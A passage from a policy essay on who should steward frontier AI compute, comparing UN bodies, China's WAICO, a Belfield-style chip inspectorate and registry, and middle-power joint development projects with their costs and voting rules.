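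The next opportunity to change this is the review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in September 2024. The review will take place during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the New York meeting must consult governments and try to agree on priorities for governing AI.

The review could lead the Assembly to give the panel a bigger job, such as publishing a regular count of each country's compute, or to open negotiations on a treaty. The Assembly could not force any country or company to hand over chips, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations to states. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

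The United States has opposed even the weak version. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote shows that other governments widely accept a UN role, but that their acceptance matters little to the United States, which has the most compute.

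### The proposed global fund

A global fund for AI is the UN proposal that comes closest to sharing out compute. An advisory body that Guterres appointed recommended it in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Governments and companies would contribute money, equipment or services. The fund would give people shared computing for training and adapting models if their countries could not otherwise get it.

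Governments accepted only a weaker version. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked the secretary-general to develop options for voluntary financing, without promising to contribute. In February 2026, at a summit in India, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

Even with the full $3 billion, the fund would be small. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger campus will cost $13.3 billion for 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $94,000 each. At that price, the entire fund would buy about 32,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of what Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026. That would be far too little to catch up with the leaders, but it could make a real difference to universities and hospitals that have almost no compute.

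Voluntary funding is also unreliable. In 2014 President Obama pledged $3 billion to the UN-backed Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries deal with climate change. The United States had paid $1 billion when he left office, and President Trump refused to pay the rest. A developing country that planned a computing centre around similar pledges could be unable to pay for the electricity.

### WAICO's members and votes

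China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC places 16 of these 37 countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, the United States or any member of the European Union. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half the world's population, but adding up their populations gives closer to 40%.

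The organisation these countries have signed up to may not legally exist yet, because its agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China ratified it on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so.

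Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Any country may apply to join, and a member may leave with at least a year's notice. A Council of all members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance, if everyone votes |
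|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

With 38 members, 18 could therefore take a decision for the whole organisation. Magliveras puts the number for 29 members at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13, so 14 would be needed. He also warns that if only three countries ratify, a single vote could carry a decision. This could happen if only two attended and one abstained, assuming that abstentions do not count as votes.

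China has no veto and no extra votes under these rules, so it has less formal power in WAICO than in the UN Security Council. Its informal influence is much greater than its formal power, because it proposed the organisation, hosts the headquarters, and is the only member that develops models close to the frontier. Other members could outvote China on a statement of principles, but a vote could not give them access to Chinese chips.

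WAICO's funding could also give some contributors more influence than others. Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and the Council can adjust these payments for ability to pay. WAICO may accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations, or earn it from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. But if a Chinese cloud company offered to fund half the budget, members that needed the money might find it hard to object.

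### What China has offered

WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building skills, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source development. This could include sharing compute, but the agreement doesn't commit anyone to provide it.

China's own promises are more specific. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi offered developing countries a total of 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional groups and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but no chips or computing time.

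The Chinese government published an action plan on the same day. It calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). This aim has no amount, deadline or list of recipients. The plan does not mention WAICO by name, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes it as "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

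China has good reason to be vague about compute, because it is short of chips itself. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, so for now China's main offer is its open-weight models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models almost a billion times and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model performance.

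A free model still needs expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model would take 18 of them, before counting the memory needed for users' requests. A ministry could manage that, but serving a whole country would take many more. Smaller open models need much less hardware, and many tasks don't require the best model.

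China could also stop supplying models to other countries. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. Countries could keep the models they already had but would fall behind as new ones came out. WAICO's agreement gives its members no stated right to future models.

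Specialists disagree about how much WAICO will achieve. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes it as both a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to draw poorer countries into using Chinese AI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been especially successful, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences. For example, she finds it hard to imagine China supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

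For a country that cannot afford the best American models, though, cheap Chinese ones are better than nothing. As with American systems, the danger is gradual lock-in, which could make leaving expensive even if WAICO allowed it.

### An inspectorate with control over chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, designed a much stronger steward in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts trade in nuclear material with countries that do not accept its inspections. Nobody has built the AI versions. They would work in four stages:

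1. **National rules.** Companies notify their government before training a model with more than a set amount of compute, initially about 10^26 operations. They also protect the model from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests.
2. **International inspection.** An International AI Agency turns the national rules into common standards and checks that companies follow them. It begins by comparing published documents, then adds remote monitoring and perhaps visits to data centres.
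3. **Chip tracking.** Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and suppliers record each transfer in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
4. **Conditional exports.** Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members refuse to sell large quantities of the newest chips to countries that do not comply with the agency's standards. A country that later complies can buy them again.

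A similar proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) would have an international organisation certify each country's regulations and leave the country to supervise its own companies. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres itself, but exports would still depend on whether the country as a whole complied. One company's violation could therefore cut off new chips to every university and hospital in the country, unless the agency had milder penalties to use first.

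Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose someone has secretly moved 2% of a data centre's registered chips. If inspectors look for 150 registered chips chosen at random, the chance that all 150 are in place is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of discovering the diversion. This method cannot find a data centre full of chips that nobody registered.

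Inspectors could also check where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since network congestion could also cause the delay. Belfield also discusses a more forceful option, in which chips slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed permission. The agency would then have great power over its members, and so would anyone who stole the signing keys.

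Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI, unlike uranium, is software that people can copy. Belfield replies that training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

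This reply works for training the next frontier model but not for existing models, since no export rule can recall an open-weight model. Belfield also assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute. He says the case for his design would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made this untrue. AI that speeds up algorithmic research makes the assumption more likely to fail.

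### Why access to chips is the inducement

Countries rarely let foreign inspectors into important facilities without getting something in return. Under Belfield's design, they would get the right to keep buying advanced chips. This is a strong incentive because a country cannot stockpile enough chips to do without new ones for long.

Suppose a country has 5% of the world's AI compute when its suppliers cut it off. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the country's share falls to 1.9% after one year, 0.7% after two and 0.3% after three, even if none of its chips break. It could still use its old chips for many purposes, but it would soon be unable to train a frontier model.

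The incentive is much weaker for poor countries, because permission to buy chips is worth little to a government that can't afford them. Belfield wants the agency to promote access as well as safety, including by providing training and help with computing infrastructure, but he does not say how much compute it should provide or who should pay. Without that help, countries with permission to buy chips would still get only what they could afford.

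The IAEA offers one precedent for going further. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that complies with its inspections can buy fuel from the reserve if its normal supply fails through no fault of its own. An AI agency could similarly protect countries from political cut-offs, but stockpiled chips would lose value much faster than uranium. The agency would do better to reserve a share of future production, or to run a data centre and replace its chips regularly.

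Suppliers also have to be willing to refuse a sale, and experience is not encouraging. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that controls nuclear exports, let India buy civilian nuclear fuel and technology, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the NPT. The United States had pushed for the exception.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that American controls on chip exports would continue for the foreseeable future. But in December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. If countries can buy chips by paying extra or befriending the American president, they have less reason to accept inspections.

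### Measuring compute before controlling it

The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, written for Italy's presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies, proposes that the G7 help found an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to every country and run jointly by its members. The consortium would set standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute, but would not at first control who gets it.

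Its first task would be to set up a Global Compute Registry. Owners of large computing clusters in member countries would have to report each cluster's location, computing power and any change of ownership. They would also have to verify the identity of anyone who rents the machines and report what kind of work the renters do, much as banks check their customers.

The consortium would then assess how compute use affects the economy, the environment and society, including how much compute different regions, industries and populations have. It would also set thresholds above which training a model counts as high-risk, and revise them regularly.

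Such a registry would fill a gap, because governments and companies now rely largely on Epoch AI's outside estimates. A steward could not divide compute fairly, or show that it had done so, without knowing who already had it. But the reports would be sensitive, since they could reveal to competitors or foreign spies which companies were preparing to train a large model.

Belfield's plan and the consortium both need a registry, but they give countries different reasons to join. A country that rejects Belfield's plan loses its supply of new chips. The consortium can offer information and influence over standards, which would probably attract countries with little compute more than those with a lot. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that a later organisation could manage access and keep dangerous users from getting enough compute to do serious damage. Companies and governments that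 foresaw this step would have a reason not to report to the registry.

Both proposals also pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a start to build on. It required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### If the United States or China refuses

The United States could probably stop either proposal by staying out. A compute registry without American data centres would miss about 72% of the compute produced since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. Belfield's export rules would not constrain American companies, which design most of the chips, unless Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea refused to make chips or supply chipmaking equipment for them. These American allies rely on the United States for their security, so they are very unlikely to refuse.

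Joining on special terms might be worse than staying out. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not oblige them to accept the inspections it requires of other members. If an AI agreement copied this, inspectors would check countries that were far behind while the leading companies went unsupervised. Belfield acknowledges that critics could accuse his design of creating an unfair divide, as they have accused the NPT. This is a central problem for preventing a permanent hierarchy, because a rule that controls access to chips but exempts the leaders would help preserve their lead.

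Extra votes might persuade the United States to join. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, did not offer weighted voting and failed to bring in the United States, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. But if votes were based on compute, the United States would have overwhelming control, and other countries would have little reason to regard the agency's decisions as their own. A compromise could require both a majority of all members and a majority weighted by compute. Poorer countries could then block unfair rules but could not impose rules on the United States.

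A Chinese refusal to join would do less damage at first. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of mistrust between the American and Chinese governments, China's objections to export controls and fears of spying. The allies could still decide which countries received American-designed chips. But they could not inspect Chinese laboratories, so their own companies would argue that inspections were slowing them down while a competitor went unchecked. That argument would have some merit, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best public closed model in December 2026.

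China could also supply countries that the agency turned away. For now it can give them models but few chips. If Huawei caught up and resumed its export plans, a country could escape inspection by changing supplier, and Belfield's inducement would be much weaker. So far only Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and the American-led scheme, according to a Reuters source cited in bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*.

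An agreement between the American and Chinese governments is possible. They agreed to hold talks on AI development and governance after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In Shanghai, Xi called for measures to prevent "loss of control", which Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes as his first known public mention of this risk for AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks safety may be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests are beginning to overlap. But the two leaders could agree on safety rules without wanting to share their compute with anyone else.

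### The case for and against a larger UN role

The best argument for the UN is that nearly every country is represented there. Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A group of rich democracies could write excellent rules without representing most of the people affected. Countries may also have more trust in inspectors from an organisation that neither the US nor China runs.

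But the UN is slow, its most powerful members can block binding action, and many of its governments do not represent their own people. Magliveras thinks the UN should have been the body to regulate AI globally, but describes it as "in tatters" and sees WAICO as a newcomer trying to take its place. Scharpf's point that veto powers cause delay would apply to any allocation of chips the General Assembly had to negotiate.

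WAICO might strengthen the UN or weaken it. Its agreement calls for convergence with the UN's work, and Magliveras argues that the UN could hardly ignore detailed rules that WAICO had agreed. Poorer countries would then have more influence than they could achieve separately. But if the rules mainly suited Chinese companies, WAICO would make one country's preferences appear to have wide international support.

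The UN's broad membership is most useful for tasks that need trust more than speed. The UN could publish the count of compute, appoint independent experts to hear appeals, and report on whether poorer countries receive what others promised them. A smaller technical agency would be better at approving shipments or allocating computing time, since it could act within days under rules governments had already agreed on.

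### How they score

Of the four, only Belfield's design has real control over something scarce, but it scores poorly on neutrality and acceptance. The scores for the two proposals are based on their published designs because nobody has tested either.

| Test | UN bodies | WAICO | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Centre for Future Generations' consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful mandate | Pass for reports and discussion, but no mandate to share out compute | Partial: it has a founding treaty, which had one ratification in early November | Pass, if countries create it by treaty | Pass for collecting data, if members agree |
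| No stake in who wins | Partial: panel members serve as individuals, but member states compete | Fail: its host and founder promotes its own AI industry | Fail if only American allies run it | Partial: rich countries would found it, but any country could join |
| Real control over something scarce | Fail | Fail so far | Pass while few suppliers make the best chips | Fail: it would control only information |
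| Published criteria | None for compute | None for matching supply with demand | Partial: common standards, but room for political exceptions | Partial: published thresholds, but no rules for allocation |
| Appeal and removal | The Assembly appoints the panel, but there are no allocations to appeal | Weak: members elect the Council's chair, but the treaty creates no appeal body | Weak: a country can comply and regain access, but has no independent appeal | Not specified |
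| Acceptance by those who lose out | Broad support, but American opposition | Unclear: no losing party has yet tested it | Doubtful: excluded countries may see it as a cartel | Unclear |

An independent court of appeal would greatly improve Belfield's design. The UN could appoint its judges, and a country that failed an inspection could ask them to overturn the result. The exporting countries would have to promise in advance to resume sales if the appeal succeeded. They could still break that promise, but only openly, after independent judges had ruled against them.

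## Joint AI development by groups of countries

Countries without a frontier developer could pool their money, chips and researchers to build one together instead of asking the leaders for a share. Few could afford to build one alone. Several researchers have proposed ways to do this jointly. In December 2026, European governments and companies launched a joint laboratory for frontier AI. It will start with over €1 billion, but one detailed estimate puts the cost of a serious attempt at about $500 billion.

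A joint model would protect the member countries from a cut-off like the one in June, provided they could also keep the chips to run it. Its benefit to other countries would depend on who owns the model, who votes and who may use it.

### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a joint project among "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some compute, but too little of each to keep up with the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio.

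The blueprint argues that a bridge power now has two bad options. If it adopts American or Chinese AI, it becomes dependent on a supplier that can copy its data, withhold the best capabilities, raise prices or end the service. If it limits its use of foreign AI to avoid this, it becomes weak, because its economy and armed forces fall behind those of countries that use AI freely. Dependency is worst in public services because citizens cannot opt out of bodies such as the tax office, whereas a company can change supplier. The June shutdown of Fable, seven months after the blueprint, was the kind of cut-off it had warned about.

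A country can avoid part of this dilemma by using American models for routine work and running open-weight models on its own machines for essential services. Abecassis and colleagues object that some open models' licences forbid military use, and that governments will probably stop companies from releasing open models once they are dangerous enough. The second objection is stronger because such a restriction would affect every future model. For now, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind.

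Countries can save money by training a model together, because training is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, which summarizes the blueprint on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. If a model costs $10 billion to train, ten countries can share the cost at $1 billion each, and each then pays only for the computing its own people use.

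The blueprint projects that the hardware for the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, while the cost of the leading training run will rise from $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion. These projections extrapolate from past growth rates and exclude researchers' pay. They also cover only one cluster and one run, while a frontier developer builds several clusters and pays for many failed experiments. At the projected growth in cluster costs of 1.9-fold a year, a group that started two years late would pay 3.6 times as much to match the leader.

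Abecassis and colleagues leave most of the terms to the founders. They name no members but suggest that some countries could join as full founders and others only as research partners. Members would contribute money, machines, data or staff, and might receive licences in proportion to their contributions. The founders would also choose whether to license the model, run it centrally for members, release it openly or combine these options.

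The blueprint recommends that governments oversee managers who can act quickly, without lengthy searches for consensus, but it gives no voting formula. It advises against relying on foreign-owned compute, because the owner could tamper with the model or cut off access to the machines. It sets no standard for protecting the project's own laboratories from theft.

This flexibility postpones the hardest arguments, including how to divide votes. Suppose Germany pays 30% of the cost and Portugal 2%. Germany might refuse to pay if every country had an equal vote. If votes were proportional to contributions, Portugal might have little more influence than it has now as a customer of an American company.

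According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many a coalition could recruit, because it includes people who left for American companies long ago and may not want to return. Citation counts also reflect the influence of papers more than experience in training huge models. The blueprint itself notes that Meta has struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of compute and data.

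### Belfield's American-led partnership

In the last part of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies build frontier models together. The project would grow in five stages:

1. The governments agree on money, partners and a site. They order the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers will already have taken the current one.
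2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model as a trial.
3. If the trial succeeds, it buys the next generation of chips and repeats the process every one or two years.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a time. Private developers can join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's.
5. Rival countries such as China get evidence about what the partnership is doing, but cannot join.

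People in member countries could send requests to a central service, or the partnership could transfer the model's parameters to a licensed company or agency in each country to adapt and run there. The second option would protect members better, because a country with its own copy could keep using it during a dispute.

Belfield considers having the countries decide by consensus, by one vote each, or by votes weighted partly by money. He expects the United States to reject all three, since it could face deadlock or lose a vote. He thinks the American government would more likely make decisions itself after informing or consulting its allies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

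Allies could still complain or leave, and Belfield thinks this would restrain Washington. But a country that left would have to leave the machines behind. The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's model for the partnership, shows this risk. Its foreign partners joined in three tiers, which determined how much technology they received and how early they got aircraft. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system and kept the aircraft Turkey had bought. Turkey had already paid about $1.4 billion towards the programme.

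The June shutdown, which the US government ordered with apparently little thought for its allies, makes a promise of consultation look weaker still.

Belfield ranks an allied project above a purely private or purely American one on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. He also admits that the fourth stage could reduce frontier projects from about four to one. That would make the hierarchy steeper for everyone outside the partnership, including any newcomer that wanted to train a large model independently.

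### Laboratories modelled on CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for a joint project without a dominant member. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, when accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Portugal. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

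Frontier AI, like particle physics, needs expensive equipment that countries could share. Belfield reports that in 2024 the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion over five to seven years on a CERN-inspired AI programme. He also explains that AI differs from particle physics, which has few direct military uses, so rivals could work side by side and publish everything. A frontier model can help with cyberattacks, and a spy could copy its stored parameters.

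A CERN for AI would therefore have to give up either being open or working on frontier AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes giving up openness. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would share the benefits only among the countries that signed, which gives other countries a reason to join but leaves those that don't without a share.

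### Intelsat's shares, votes and rockets

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, tied money, votes and access together more closely than CERN. Eleven countries founded it in August 1964 to run a worldwide communications system. Each member's share of the votes matched its share of the investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61%. Western European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them.

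The *Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1964) required important decisions to win at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the share held by the largest member, Comsat. That threshold was 73.5% at the start. The other members held only 39% in total, so they could not pass an important decision without Comsat. Comsat needed 12.5 points from them, so the European members could block it by voting together. On some matters, however, the margin dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so Comsat could overrule Europe with their support.

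New members could take up to 17% between them, reducing every founder's share in proportion. Comsat's 61% share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (61 × 0.83). Comsat also managed the satellites day to day.

A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. Each member's share was now based on its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. Comsat's share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s as other countries' traffic grew. Because the founders had started with a temporary agreement, the weaker members could negotiate again once they were more valuable as customers.

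The United States still controlled access to rockets after it had lost control of the votes. In 1974 it launched Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, on condition that its owners did not use it commercially. The dispute over that condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane. An AI coalition could similarly have full voting control over its model but be unable to train the next one without American chips.

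Intelsat's rules would suit a central AI service better than a project that gives each member a copy of the model's parameters. An Intelsat member that used twice as many satellite circuits paid twice as much, and it lost the service if it left. A member with its own copy of a model could leave and keep using it, so the others would need another way to keep it paying, such as offering access to future models.

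### The price of reaching the frontier

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimated how much a coalition would have to spend to reach the frontier. He wrote it days after the June shutdown and calls his figures informed guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over about four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
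| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power to use before the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

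Leicht's total is far higher than the blueprint's projections, mainly because it covers the cost of a whole company that has to stay at the frontier. It is therefore the better guide to what a lasting contender would need.

Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Their combined output is roughly $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of it. They could borrow that much, and Leicht compares the total to Germany's special debt packages. The politics would be much harder than the financing, since each government would have to defend the spending for years before it had a model to show voters.

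The European laboratory's initial funding is €1 billion. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so the funding would cover less than a month of that rent. Even if reaching the frontier cost only a third of what Leicht estimates, it would still cost more than 100 times the laboratory's initial funding.

Europe's planned data centres would not close the gap either. The blueprint expected five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, and the first sites will probably not operate until about mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Together, the five sites' half a million chips would be a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary, and other users will want them too.

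The leaders are also adding computing power. A Blackwell chip, the kind in Leicht's estimate, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 3 million of them would equal roughly 7 million H100s. If Broadcom kept shipping Google's chips at the rate it did in the third quarter of 2026, Google could add that much computing power in less than a year. A coalition that took four years would need better methods as well as more chips.

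The blueprint proposes to make up some of the difference with better algorithms, and points to DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier for less money. Leicht doubts this would be enough, because a developer with more compute can test more ideas and can copy a clever method once it becomes known. He also warns that the widely quoted costs of Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

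The coalition would also need foreign AI agents to do much of its early research. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models. If Cotra is right about AI research, hiring more people would not make up for weaker agents. Leicht still thinks a fully funded project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well.

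### Whether the United States would sell the chips

According to its notes, the blueprint's plan assumes continued access to chips that American companies sell. The US government could stop those sales quickly. Leicht expects it to consider doing so if the project begins to succeed, because American intelligence agencies would not want models with dangerous cyber capabilities to spread.

He answers that the coalition could threaten to retaliate. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies make equipment and memory that the American AI industry needs, and a coalition could withhold these if the United States stopped supplying chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) also think this kind of leverage is valuable in almost every plausible future, including ones where the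 country has no frontier model.

The threat has a serious weakness, though, because Leicht himself doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join. Without South Korea, the coalition would lose most of its influence over memory and would depend heavily on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Withholding new machines would slow the construction of future factories, while an American ban would stop chip deliveries to the coalition at once. ASML could add pressure by refusing to service existing machines, but American export rules cover some equipment that contains American technology.

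Brookings prefers not to use these supplies as weapons, since that could provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. It recommends that members stockpile chips, use portable software and focus on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as how capable it is. Their governments would promise to buy the resulting systems. EU public bodies alone spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small guaranteed share would be worth more than most research grants.

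In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete on how well they adopt frontier AI. Adopting it is much cheaper than building it and would probably benefit most countries more, for as long as foreign companies keep selling access. It would also make these countries more dependent on those companies.

### What governments did in 2026

Governments took mostly small steps towards joint development in 2026. In April Britain said it would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted an alliance with Germany, as Hogg (2026) reports in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*. Solomon visited Berlin in November, but the talks brought no new funding terms or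 deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026).

Canada and the EU went further on 30 October, when they promised in their *Joint Statement* (2026) to work together on AI infrastructure, including cloud services, compute, data and models. Canada will also join the EU's supercomputing programme, according to McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026).

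The closest step to the Oxford blueprint is the European Future AI Lab, which the French president's office announced on 2 December (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The lab will be a public-private venture working on frontier models, and its founders expect it to start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). At a summit in Paris that week, the European Commission's president and the head of ASML backed several European AI projects (Kitson, *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, 2026).

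Two days before the launch, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If the envoy was right, 5 to 14 months will remain when the laboratory opens.

### Whether another contender makes the race worse

A new contender could make AI development more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. In this model, adding teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially when willingness to take risks matters more than skill.

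An extra team adds to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic because it might win. A coalition a year behind would add little, although it would give thieves another model to steal. The objection therefore gets stronger as the project gets closer to success. The coalition might be more careful than a private company, as the blueprint suggests, because it would not depend on quick profits. But governments that had spent hundreds of billions would also be impatient for results.

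Some people who share this worry want middle powers to unite to prevent artificial superintelligence rather than to develop AI together. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that they sign a binding agreement to do this, without assuming that the United States or China would cooperate at first. The plan is based on the view that middle powers cannot seriously compete in the AI race. It would not add another competitor, but middle powers would need the same kind of leverage over the leaders as in Leicht's project, and would use it to demand a much larger concession.

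Supporters of joint development reply that outsiders gain bargaining power even if their model stays behind. Ben Harack, who co-wrote the blueprint, expects middle powers that work together to be "a strong third voice" between the United States and China, according to the University of Oxford. Whether their own model gives them bargaining power depends on what else they could use. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 to a country, a free open-weight model 60, and the coalition's own model 45. An American company can charge up to 40 with or without the coalition's model, because above that price the country would do better with the free open-weight model.

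But if other developers stop releasing open models, the company could charge up to 100 without the coalition's model and only 55 with it. A joint model that stays behind the frontier is therefore mostly insurance against the end of open releases. Those releases could end, since Chinese agencies have discussed restricting foreign downloads.

Leicht thinks even this insurance is poor value. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, a second-best model will not protect anyone, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. His argument is convincing for tasks such as defending a network against attackers with a better model. It is weaker for a hospital or tax office, which could manage with a model several months old. But to keep those services running, a government may need only saved copies of today's open models and enough chips to run them, which would cost a small fraction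 of $500 billion.

A credible plan for a separate project could also help allies before anyone builds a model. Belfield suggests that they could use the threat of it to win better terms in an American-led project. He calls the separate project a second-best option and doubts that East Asian allies would risk losing American military protection over it, so Washington might not take the threat seriously.

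### Steward for others or a club

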